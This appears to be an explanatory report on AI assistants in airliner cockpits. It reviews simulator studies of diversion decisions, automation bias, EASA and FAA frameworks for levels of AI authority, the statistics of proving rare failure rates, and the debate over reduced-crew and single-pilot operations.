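With continuous support, the pilot has been looking at the list during the cruise and has a rough idea of the weather at Berlin and Leipzig. When Hamburg closes, the highlights change, but the software doesn't propose an airport. The pilot has to decide what matters, perhaps by asking which airport the airline prefers and where everyone else will go. A pilot who thinks to ask the second question will probably choose Berlin.

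Half of the pilots with continuous support still chose Hanover without considering the traffic. The highlights may have contributed by marking Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway as harmless. Several pilots with highlights agreed that the runway was fine but found the red hard to ignore.

Only the increase from one pilot to six is statistically significant. The gap between six and four could easily be due to chance, so the study's evidence that recommendations alone mislead pilots is stronger than its evidence that continuous support protects them. Both pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and looked for their own options.

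### Did the AI make decisions faster?

In another scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. Pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than without AI, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support and 119 seconds sooner with both. The 85-second difference falls just short of statistical significance.

When a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone. This result also falls short of the usual standard, but the pilots' comments suggest a reason for it. Many of those with continuous support had already thought of Casablanca as the place to divert to in an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who were seeing the list for the first time had to check the recommendation before deciding. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca,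 so the AI may have affected how quickly they decided, but it hardly affected their choice of destination.

Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept flying. It helped little when Hamburg closed, since most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing and now had plenty of time. Decision times in the Hamburg scenario did not differ significantly between the groups.

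Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations useful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle. One pilot with continuous support felt that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me".

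The groups were small, with eight pilots each, and the pilots flew alone, without a colleague who might have mentioned the traffic. The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula with no machine learning, but it used so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why it ranked one airport above another.

### Why pilots want to edit the criteria

The formula in *Beyond Recommendations* gave each airport a score for every criterion, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. A simplified example with invented scores, from 0 to 1, shows how much depends on the weights:

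| Airport | Closeness | Ground services | Total, equal weights | Total, 80% closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, the software recommends B, which is reasonable if the destination has closed and the passengers need hotels. If a passenger is having a heart attack, closeness matters far more, so A is better. The data are correct in both cases, and the recommendation is wrong only if the weights reflect the wrong aim.

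In the study, the software set its criteria according to the type of emergency, and pilots who received recommendations could change them. Some removed or relaxed a criterion they considered unimportant to see whether their favourite airport would move up. One pilot couldn't get the software to recommend his choice and reconsidered it. Others adjusted the criteria until the software recommended theirs. They took this as confirmation, although it mainly showed that their choice fitted their own assumptions.

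Five pilots said they valued being able to edit the criteria. Others wanted to hide airports, keep some at the top of the list or set their own criteria before seeing any recommendation. Far more pilots, 17, asked what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, while only a few asked how the software calculated its results. For these pilots, following their intentions mainly meant letting them see whether a figure measured what they wanted to know.

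### DLR's Virtual Co-Pilot

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a similar assistant, the Virtual Co-Pilot, partly with single-pilot flying in mind. It runs on the tablets pilots already carry. DLR (2025) reports that seven crews of two airline pilots used it in a cockpit simulator to choose an airport after a technical fault. Eleven of the 14 pilots said it helped them decide more quickly, and all found it very useful. DLR also found that pilots trusted the assistant when it took their criteria into account. These opinions are encouraging, but DLR was testing its own product, and the opinions don't show how much time the crews saved or whether they chose better airports.

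In a separate online study of an early version, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz gave 14 current or former A320 pilots two faults to deal with (*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*). In one, a jammed rudder limited the aircraft to landing in crosswinds of 15 knots or less. In the other, a hydraulic leak left the crew able to lower the landing gear but not raise it again. An abandoned landing would then use much more fuel, so choosing an airport largely committed the crew to that region.

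The prototype let pilots filter airports by crosswind, distance, fuel on arrival and spare runway length. It also ranked the airports, giving every criterion equal weight. An airport ranked higher the closer it was to an imaginary airport with the best value on every criterion, and the further it was from one with the worst value on every criterion.

Most pilots liked the filters and the map. They had more trouble with a chart that compared airports using coloured bars, which most thought was complex enough to need practice. Thirteen of the 14 said the filters didn't cover what airlines need, and pilots suggested adding maintenance, medical care, ground handling and a second runway in case the first one closed. Twelve wanted the map to show the planned route, which the developers had left out.

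The pilots could not operate the prototype themselves, did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time and faced no urgent decisions. Paul and colleagues avoided urgent faults because crews facing one would go to the nearest suitable airport without using the tool much. The study can help improve the design, but it cannot show whether the assistant would help a busy crew.

### Few alerts or a talkative assistant

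Pilots can ask for help only if they know they need it. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that spoke up unasked with one that waited for questions. In a simulator, 23 pilots, most of them private pilots, flew a single-engine Beechcraft. The flights recreated the conditions of fatal accidents, with a fully loaded aircraft taking off from a mountain airport in extreme heat.

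The first assistant, LISA, compared the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and gave short warnings, for example about a dangerous runway or low airspeed. The second was Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, which could look up aircraft manuals and other aviation material. Pilots could speak or type questions to it.

On the first flight, the engine was not producing full power. The only sign was that it turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The safe response was to abandon the take-off. About 80% of the pilots with LISA did so, but all of those with the language model continued and crashed.

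On the second flight, the engine worked, and pilots had two attempts to climb clear of the mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36% of the other group. Nine of the 11 pilots in the other group had stopped using the language model by then. The two who still used it asked how to set the flaps for take-off and got the wrong answer, which was to extend them slightly. That setting is right for many training aircraft but reduced this one's performance, and both pilots crashed.

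The wrong advice contributed to these crashes, but they might have happened anyway, since most pilots already held the same mistaken belief and others crashed without asking. Its worst effect was to reassure pilots who had doubts. They could have rejected the answer, but it matched what they expected.

The large difference between the groups partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. They built LISA from accident reports and then tested it on recreated accidents, where the right warning made the solution easy. LISA also differed from the language model in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speaking up unasked, keeping messages short and having better information. No group flew without an assistant. An assistant that speaks unasked can also distract the crew with false warnings on an ordinary flight, and the study did not measure this.

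### Why refusing advice is hard under time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. In a simulator study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message that their other instruments did not support. All of them shut down the engine, although they later said such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Many also remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

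Following the assistant's advice can be reasonable when time is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew has 60 seconds to choose an airport but needs 90 seconds to check the recommended one properly. If the assistant is usually right, accepting its advice is the better choice, so the crew will also accept it when it is wrong. Their right to refuse helps only if they get a reason to refuse within those 60 seconds.

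Designers can give pilots such a reason by showing what the advice is based on. *Beyond Recommendations* summarises earlier research in which explanations often made people trust wrong advice more. Showing the model's confidence helped more reliably, but only if that confidence matched its accuracy. A simpler measure would be to state what the system has left out. A line such as "traffic not considered" next to Hanover takes a second to read and shows the pilot what still needs checking.

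The pilots' unions demand that the assistant offer several options, which keeps the choice open. But comparing options takes time, and their order still influences the choice. After Hamburg airport closed, the software offered up to three alternatives, and six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations picked the first one.

The assistant can also wait to give advice until the pilot has formed an opinion. One captain in the diversion study said he keeps his preference to himself at first, because a first officer who hears it may simply agree. Studies in other fields have found that making people decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance. But people get no help while they are thinking, and they tend to dislike this approach. Continuous support reduces this problem by moving much of the thinking to the cruise, but it adds something to monitor on every flight, including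 the great majority that never divert.

Requiring confirmation before the system acts gives the pilot a chance to stop a mistake, but each request interrupts the pilot's work, and a pilot short of time may approve it without reading it. A system that acts unless the pilot objects interrupts less, but the pilot may be too busy to object to an action they don't want.

Letting the pilot easily correct the assistant takes the least work when the assistant is right, because the pilot does nothing. Miller and Dorneich recommend telling users about changes to a display and letting them return quickly to the previous one. They consider an off switch a coarser remedy. But the pilot still has to notice the mistake, and some actions are hard to undo. A pilot can restore a map in a second, but may not be able to restart an engine that the assistant has shut down. For such actions, confirming first is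 worth the extra work.

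## What does introducing cockpit AI gradually achieve?

Gradual introduction limits the harm a faulty system can do while engineers and pilots are still finding its faults. It cannot prove that the system is safe enough for an airliner, because even thousands of hours without an incident reveal little about rare failures. Many pilots also suspect that it will lead to smaller crews, since an assistant that helps two pilots could later help an airline fly with one.

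### Four ways of going slowly

Suppose an airline buys an assistant that plans route and altitude changes. The airline can introduce it gradually in four ways, separately or together.

Cockpit AI introduced gradually can start by giving advice and later take action. At first the assistant only suggests a new altitude, and a pilot who agrees sets it. Later the assistant sets the altitude itself. While it just advises, a mistake affects the aircraft only if a pilot acts on it. Pilots do act on some mistakes, as the diversions to Hanover showed, but once the assistant acts by itself, the pilot can at best object in time.

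The airline can also begin with the phases of flight in which mistakes are easiest to correct. A crew in cruise usually has minutes to notice a wrong altitude, while a crew approaching a mountain airport may have seconds. Cruise still carries risk, though, and Air France 447 was cruising when its autopilot disconnected.

New equipment usually goes from the simulator to a test aircraft and then into service, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system did. In a simulator, engineers can stage a hundred engine failures in a week without endangering anyone, but only in conditions that somebody thought to program. A test aircraft adds real weather and sensors, but it flies few hours, with pilots who expect trouble. Engineers can see how the system performs with a tired crew on an ordinary night only once it is in service.

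Silent running comes between testing and use. The assistant runs on normal flights with its screen off, and engineers later compare its recorded suggestions with what the crew did. An airline can collect thousands of hours this way without exposing passengers to the assistant's mistakes. But if 50 of 1,000 suggestions differ from the crew's choices, someone has to work out who was right in each case without being able to observe how the suggestion would have turned out. Pilots also don't see the advice during silent running, so engineers can't learn how pilots react to it or whether they rely on it too much.

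### Who holds authority at each of EASA's levels?

EASA's four levels of AI range from advising to acting, and Halldale notes that the agency divides them further. The table follows the scheme in EASA's concept paper (2024), which introduced the idea of "human-AI teaming" at Level 2.

| Level | What the system does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | The pilot, as now |
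| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | The pilot |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose a decision or action | The pilot |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the pilot's direction | The pilot |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can decide and act | Partly the system, with the pilot supervising |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with safeguards | Mainly the system; a person can step in when safety requires it |
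| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | The system, with nobody overseeing it in real time |

The largest change for a pilot comes between 2A and 2B. At 2A, the assistant might fly a diversion the captain has ordered, while at 2B it might change the route on its own as the captain watches. The unions' rule that a pilot must start every action would stop the sequence at about 2A.

A low-level system can still be high-risk. A Level 1 assistant that gives the wrong take-off speed could cause a crash, whereas a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights could hardly hurt anyone. The levels describe only who acts, so regulators still have to assess separately how bad a failure would be.

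EASA's current plan is its AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides by Waller, dates the plan's "consolidation" phase to 2024–2027 and places a "pushing barriers" phase after it. During consolidation, EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024, the first proposed rules in November 2025 and draft guidance for Level 3 on 3 June 2026. EASA describes that draft as the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. The agency has therefore drafted guidance for machines that work without supervision before finishing its rules for those that only advise. Early drafts give manufacturers time to prepare, but this one can hardly have drawn on experience from airline cockpits.

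### Starting where a failure would do least harm

The American approach puts more weight on the consequences of failure. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, calls for introducing AI incrementally and adapting how it is checked as experience grows. Under its "safety continuum", regulators demand the strongest evidence where an accident would be worst. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency plans to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, without the assurance that scheduled passenger flights would need.

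Trying AI on drones first keeps early mistakes away from passengers, but the experience may not transfer well to airliners. AI on a bridge-inspection drone doesn't have to deal with icing at 35,000 feet or work with a tired captain.

The FAA's modest example of machine learning already in use is the development of the risk models in the latest standards for collision avoidance systems. Its roadmap calls a machine learning algorithm "learned AI" if it stays fixed once the designer has finished it, and "learning AI" if it keeps adapting in operation. The FAA wants separate methods of assurance for the two.

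The agency also objects to treating AI as a member of the crew. Its roadmap states that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", because calling it one blurs who is responsible and leads pilots to expect human kinds of error. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) discourages the words "assistant" and "teaming", although "teaming" is central to EASA's Level 2.

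That framework sorts automation by task. Assistive automation helps a pilot do the task. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but the pilot can still do the task. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing it. An airline that moves a task from supervised to alternative automation loses the pilot's monitoring, and one that moves it to autonomous automation also loses the pilot as a backup. Either change can leave the pilot's display looking much the same.

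### DARWIN, JARVIS and the X-62A

In Europe, the DARWIN project moved its digital co-pilot from simulators to a real aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights near Gorizia, Italy, in May 2025, with four test pilots and a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera. The pilots began with standard flight patterns, then acted out emergencies. The system gave several levels of alert and took over some tasks when a pilot pretended to be drowsy, and it started an emergency landing procedure when a pilot pretended to be incapacitated. It also suggested diversions and contacted air traffic control when a passenger was supposedly ill.

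The partners call the trials successful. Four flights can show that the parts work together in the air, but pretending to be drowsy is a weak test of whether a system detects real drowsiness.

The JARVIS project's airborne assistant is at an earlier stage. DLR (2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. The assistant, developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, followed the pilots' radio exchanges and helped them with clearances during taxi and take-off. It also supported decisions in cruise and helped prepare the arrival. Each pilot handled three situations with and without the assistant, so researchers can compare each pilot with themselves, which matters in so small a group. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, workload and awareness of the situation. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*,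 published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, describes the data as still under evaluation. No results appear to have been published by October 2026.

DARPA's dogfighting tests are the boldest example of gradual introduction. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, and the team found that the flights differed in some ways from the simulations. The aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and by September 2023 was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

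The X-62A's pilots could therefore let an unproven system do something dangerous without relying on it completely. Airline pilots aren't in the same position, because they haven't spent weeks studying one experimental system and they have other work to do while supervising an AI.

### What uneventful hours prove

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn is about 3. A failure rate above roughly 3/*n* would therefore make *n* hours without a failure less than 5% likely, so this is the 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean record.

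| Hours without a failure | Upper bound per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |

A test programme of 200 uneventful hours, about as much flying as the Ribbit researchers reviewed, would still be compatible with a failure every three days of continuous flight. To put an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour on the failure rate, a hundred airliners would each have to fly 3,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurred in that time, the total required would rise from 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

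The last row shows the usual target for failures that would destroy an airliner. The world's airlines would need about 43 years to demonstrate that target if they fly some 70 million hours a year. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on analysing the design, testing its parts and adding backups. Machine learning makes the design harder to analyse, and flying more hours can't make up for that.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that someone notices every failure and that test hours resemble later service. If dangerous wind shear occurs in one hour out of 1,000, 200 hours of flying have only an 18% chance of including any. Engineers may learn more from a week of well-chosen wind-shear tests in a simulator than from another 200 hours of calm flying.

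These numbers are also the best argument for gradual introduction. A system whose worst failure is a nuisance can enter service with a few thousand hours of evidence and gather more in use, but it shouldn't move an airliner's controls on the same evidence. Gradual introduction helps if the system's authority grows no faster than the evidence for it, and how many years this takes matters much less.

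### Trust can outrun the evidence

A pilot's trust grows with personal experience, which is far too limited for judging rare errors. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a pilot flies 700 hours a year with it. That pilot has a 93% chance of seeing no such error all year, so most pilots would reasonably tell each other that the assistant works. Yet an airline with 300 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would have about 105 of these errors annually.

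The Ribbit pilots came to trust the system more in smooth cruise, but they kept a hand over the switch near the ground. A less careful crew could relax on approach because the system had done well in cruise, even though it may perform worse on approach. Slow introduction adds to the problem by giving pilots more time to get used to the assistant and lose practice at the task it does. By the time the assistant gets authority to act, pilots may be less able to catch its errors than when it only advised.

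Pooling records from the whole fleet partly solves this problem. The FAA wants designers and operators to monitor flights for conditions the designer did not foresee. If an airline also told its pilots about the 105 errors and when they happened, the pilots could base their trust on more than their own uneventful year.

### What an update does to the record

Engineers will want to retrain a model when they find errors in it. The retrained version may be better on average, but it is a different system, and the 300,000 hours came from the old one. EASA lists model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to.

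The more a new version of the AI differs from the old one, the less of the old version's record still applies. Engineers can run both versions on the recorded flights and check where they disagree. If they differ once in 10,000 cases, most of the old experience remains relevant. But a new failure could occur in those few cases, or in a situation that the recordings don't include. Running the new version in the background on normal flights before pilots start using it would catch some of these failures.

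The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Frequent changes are a good way to develop an aircraft quickly, but they left no single version with much of a track record. A briefing by the FAA (2023) records that the regulator's advisers had raised this problem and wanted a roadmap covering procedures for updating models in systems already certified. AI that keeps learning would make the problem worse, because the system could change between flights.

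### Do small steps lead to fewer pilots?

Pilots' unions fear that individually reasonable steps will add up to an unreasonable change. An AI assistant would first help two pilots, then help one while the other sleeps, and eventually airlines would order aircraft with a single seat in the cockpit. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports that unions see this as a slippery slope to having no pilot at all.

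People openly propose using cockpit AI to fly with fewer pilots. This strengthens the argument that gradual introduction will lead to smaller crews, although slippery-slope arguments are often weak because nothing forces anyone to take the next step. DARWIN's partners say their system is meant particularly for reduced-crew or single-pilot flying, and DLR expects the JARVIS results to show how far an assistant could support such flying. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) mentions aids that reduce workload "and crew sizes" as examples of the lower-risk applications to start with. Pilots who help test an assistant may therefore be helping to make the case for smaller crews.

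But a good record with two pilots would be poor evidence for flying with one, because much of that safety could come from the second pilot catching the assistant's errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that each pilot independently misses one error in ten. With two pilots, an error gets past both about once in a million hours. With one pilot and the same assistant, an error gets through about once in 100,000 hours.

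### EASA's study of reduced-crew operations

EASA commissioned a study of whether reduced-crew operations could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. The study covered operations with one pilot at the controls for part of the cruise (eMCOs) or for the whole flight (SiPOs).

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined a survey, a literature review, interviews with industry and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes at a time, including time to wake up and be briefed. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for cruise-only single-pilot flying.

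One reason was that a lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, so the resting pilot may not be much help at first. If the cabin rapidly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

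Fatigue also affected the pilot on duty. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague in the next seat would usually notice this. In an older simulation, other crew members took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of it.

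*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) looked at flights with one pilot throughout and cites American accident data from the 1980s. In scheduled airline flying, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. In charter and similar flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Those aircraft lacked today's automation, and a system like Autoland might have saved some of them.

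The finding about cruise-only flying does not establish that it is dangerous. The researchers used current cockpits as their reference, and manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. Some of the simulator results came from small groups and showed no harm. Crews who had just ended a single-pilot segment handled an engine fire as well as the others did, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. Even so, anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to show that it is safe, and the manufacturers had not done so.

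EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews before it published the study in June 2025. Its January plan moved the date from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The agency now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" for crews of two, and will consider reduced crews only if the new technology has first been shown to help in normal two-pilot flying. This is cautious, but it also uses two-pilot flying to test the technology for reduced crews, which is what the unions fear. *RCO Update* (2025), from ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, warns that the underlying pressure to reduce crews has not ended.

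### How many pilots would accept it?

Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and prospective commercial pilots online for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*. Most of the pilots (101, or 80.8%) rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for having a single pilot only during cruise and 1.59 for having a single pilot throughout the flight. Those who were more open to the cruise-only option wanted highly reliable automation, ground support and clear procedures.

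Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews, but the correlation was only 0.32, so trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Many pilots described automation as a valuable aid that couldn't replace a second pilot. A manufacturer that wins pilots' trust in an assistant therefore shouldn't expect them to accept smaller crews as a result.

Pilots' fear for their jobs was not significantly linked to their acceptance of cockpit AI. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that pilots object mainly to protect their jobs, because the questions about job insecurity didn't measure it very reliably and the pilots volunteered to take part. The sample also included people still in training and isn't representative of pilots worldwide.

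### Why manufacturers and airlines are interested

Manufacturers argue that today's automation already allows one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that further systems could compensate for the absence of a second pilot. AviTrader reports a similar view of the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, on the grounds that they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest, but two might be enough if only one had to be at the controls in cruise. Supporters also cite a forecast pilot shortage and more flexible scheduling.

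Cost is a legitimate reason, since cheaper flights benefit passengers and money saved on crews could pay for safety elsewhere, but the savings are less certain than they look. Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same and that real savings would depend on longer permitted duty hours, which they saw no sign of. Meanwhile, airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. Pilots might get more chances to sleep on board, though the researchers couldn't establish whether they would be better rested.

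The European Cockpit Association's technical director replied that the push is "commercially driven" and doesn't address any gap in safety, according to African Pilot. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without regulators' support, projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which tests advanced automation, may remain in research for some years.

### What each step needs

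Before a step begins, the airline and the regulator should write down what would justify the next one, because almost any record can look good enough if they choose the criteria after seeing the results. For the route assistant, they might require 3,000 hours of silent running, a set number of simulated emergencies with ordinary line pilots, and a limit on bad suggestions per flight. They should also state which version of the software the evidence covers.

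To be able to withdraw an AI assistant, an airline needs an off switch, but it also has to keep the old procedure, train pilots to use it, and decide in advance which events would take the assistant out of service and who can order that. Going back gets harder as the airline adapts to the new system. Reinstalling the previous software on most of the recalled A320s took hours, but an airline that had stopped hiring second pilots would need years to replace them. Any cut in crew numbers should therefore come last and require its own approval. Approval of an assistant for two pilots shouldn't count as partial approval for flying with one.

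The decision also has to be public enough for pilots to challenge it. EASA's reduced-crew study only partly met this standard. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, records that pilots' unions sat on the consultation group and that the public can download the project's reports. But the researchers stayed off social media and out of public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. EASA also asked them to stop updating and promoting the project's own website, so that the agency's page would be the only official source of project news. Answers to common questions, drafted in response to growing criticism, were still awaiting EASA's approval when the project ended. Silence is unlikely to reassure pilots who already suspect a hidden plan to remove them, even when the study supports their view.

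## How can pilots take part in design, and does it help?

Pilots who help design a cockpit assistant notice confusing displays and missing functions that engineers overlook. They have the most influence early on, but most projects bring them in after somebody has decided what the system is for. There is reasonable evidence that taking part makes people more willing to use a system, but much less evidence that it makes the system safer.

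### From being told to sharing decisions

Pilots can take part in four ways:

| Form | What pilots do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what the system does | How they use it |
| Being tested | Use a prototype while researchers watch | Mostly screens, wording and alerts |
| Being consulted | Describe their needs and comment on plans | The purpose, if developers ask early and listen |
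| Sharing decisions | Help decide what to build and whether to continue | The purpose, at any stage |

Suppose a manufacturer plans an assistant that would let one pilot fly alone during cruise. Pilots who test it can report that a warning is too quiet. Pilots consulted at the start could ask instead for an assistant that helps two pilots with the weather. They can stop the project only if they share in the decisions. Sometimes manufacturers don't even inform pilots, as when Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals.

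Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, uses NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness to explain why developers should involve users early. In the first two steps, developers decide who is in charge and whether one person or a crew will use the AI. In steps three to six, they build and test prototypes, which largely settles how people will work with the AI. Developers who ignore users until after step six can do little except train them, and Kirwan considers training people to operate a badly designed system a poor strategy.

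Outside aviation, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people who would have to oversee an AI system helped to design it. The aim was an interface that would support their motivation and autonomy as well as their performance.

### How DLR developed its advisory system

DLR has been developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) since 2021 to study AI decision support in airliners. According to Würfel and Flemisch (2024), in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*, the project started from the requirement that the system use AI and advise crews in emergencies. Pilots could therefore influence what advice it gave, but not whether it should use AI at all. They took part in four stages:

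1. **Interviews.** Seven airline pilots described where they needed help. They wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route, and a system that could tell them what a technical fault meant for the flight. They worried that they might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much effort.
2. **Use cases.** The developers wrote out what the crew and the system would do in particular situations, such as a cargo fire that forces a diversion.
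3. **Mock-up.** Pilots clicked through a rough version and said what they were thinking. A hidden person supplied the "AI" answers, so the developers could study what pilots needed before any AI worked.
4. **Simulator.** Seven airline pilots used a working demonstrator in an Airbus A321 simulator during five emergencies.

The mock-up shaped how IPAS explains its ratings. The system shows separate pieces of information behind a rating, such as the wind and the runway, and pilots combine them with what they already know. The developers decided that pilots didn't need to understand the algorithm.

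In the simulator, pilots said the system helped them choose an airport. They asked for it to use wording closer to their own, estimate the fuel left on arrival and show their "Plan B" options. They also misread the display in ways that the developers could hardly have done themselves. Small green and red arrows showed how much a factor mattered to the AI, but some pilots thought they showed a trend, so an arrow beside the wind could suggest that the wind was about to change. Some pilots thought red meant that a value was outside its limits, while others thought it meant only that the AI rated the value badly.

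These findings are useful, but they concern how well pilots understood the system. Würfel and Flemisch had not yet compared the decisions of crews with and without IPAS.

### Which remarks changed the design?

The pilots interviewed at the start asked for help with planning ahead on normal flights, but DLR worked on emergencies first. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) then extended IPAS to normal flights, partly because airlines might not pay for a tool that crews need only in rare emergencies.

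Three pilots and four researchers met for a day to work out what IPAS could do on normal flights. They passed around sheets of ideas, drew screens and built models from Lego. Their main proposal was a function that monitors weather, traffic and official notices throughout the flight and suggests how to respond. DLR had already chosen to cover normal flights, but the workshop strongly influenced what the system would do on them.

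Later tests mostly led to changes in the screens. Pilots tried the prototypes alongside an engineer or a computer scientist, and Ternus does not always record which of them made a remark.

| What came up in testing | What changed |
|---|---|
| The whole route would not fit on a horizontal timeline | Ternus kept the vertical one |
| Some pilots think in time, others in distance | Each event showed both |
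| Pilots already know the activities listed at the top of the screen | The list went |
| The button "Start Option Support" was unclear | It became "Plan Diversion" |
| A tester looked for the destination's alternate airports on the page of nearby airports | Nothing, because time was short |

In the final simulator trial, other pilots looked for the alternates in the same place, and everyone supported putting them there.

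### More transparency without more trust

That trial compared two versions of the interface. Eighteen pilots, in two groups of nine, each flew two scenarios. Both groups saw the system's messages, but only one group could open extra pages that gave reasons, data sources and a confidence level. Ternus had written the "AI" messages by hand.

Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would like to use the system regularly. Trust was similar in the groups with and without the extra pages. The only significant difference among the many trust questions came after the second scenario, when pilots with the extra pages were more inclined to say they had enough information to trust the system adequately. They averaged 3.78 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 for the others. Because there were so many questions, this difference could be due to chance.

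A later poster, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), reports a similar result for two levels of transparency in IPAS. More transparency did not necessarily raise trust, but it helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. DLR has published only a short summary, without figures.

If the finding holds, it is better news than a general rise in trust would have been, because some recommendations deserve less trust. A pilot who can see that the assistant recommended an airport based on a two-hour-old weather report will rightly trust that recommendation less. Several pilots in the trial asked for such timestamps. Pilots in DLR's wider research project wanted to know a recommendation's limits as well as the reasons for it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*.

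But pilots can feel well informed and still accept bad advice. To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to give pilots both good and bad advice and count how often they accept each. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments in which more transparency did not necessarily lead to better outcomes.

Ternus also excluded a nineteenth pilot because an interface error had disrupted the session. This was reasonable for comparing the two groups, but it removed a rare chance to see how a pilot reacts when the system really fails.

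### HAIKU's 165 requirements

The EU-funded HAIKU project turned human-factors research into a checklist for aviation AI. The checklist's 165 requirements cover eight areas, from roles and responsibilities to training and staffing, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. Most are written as questions, such as whether the human can reject a task the AI assigns, or whether training has shown pilots the AI giving wrong advice.

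Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe how a project uses the questions. A human-factors specialist goes through them with the design's owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up. For each question, the group decides that the design meets the requirement, that the requirement is irrelevant, that it is too early to tell, or that the design has to change.

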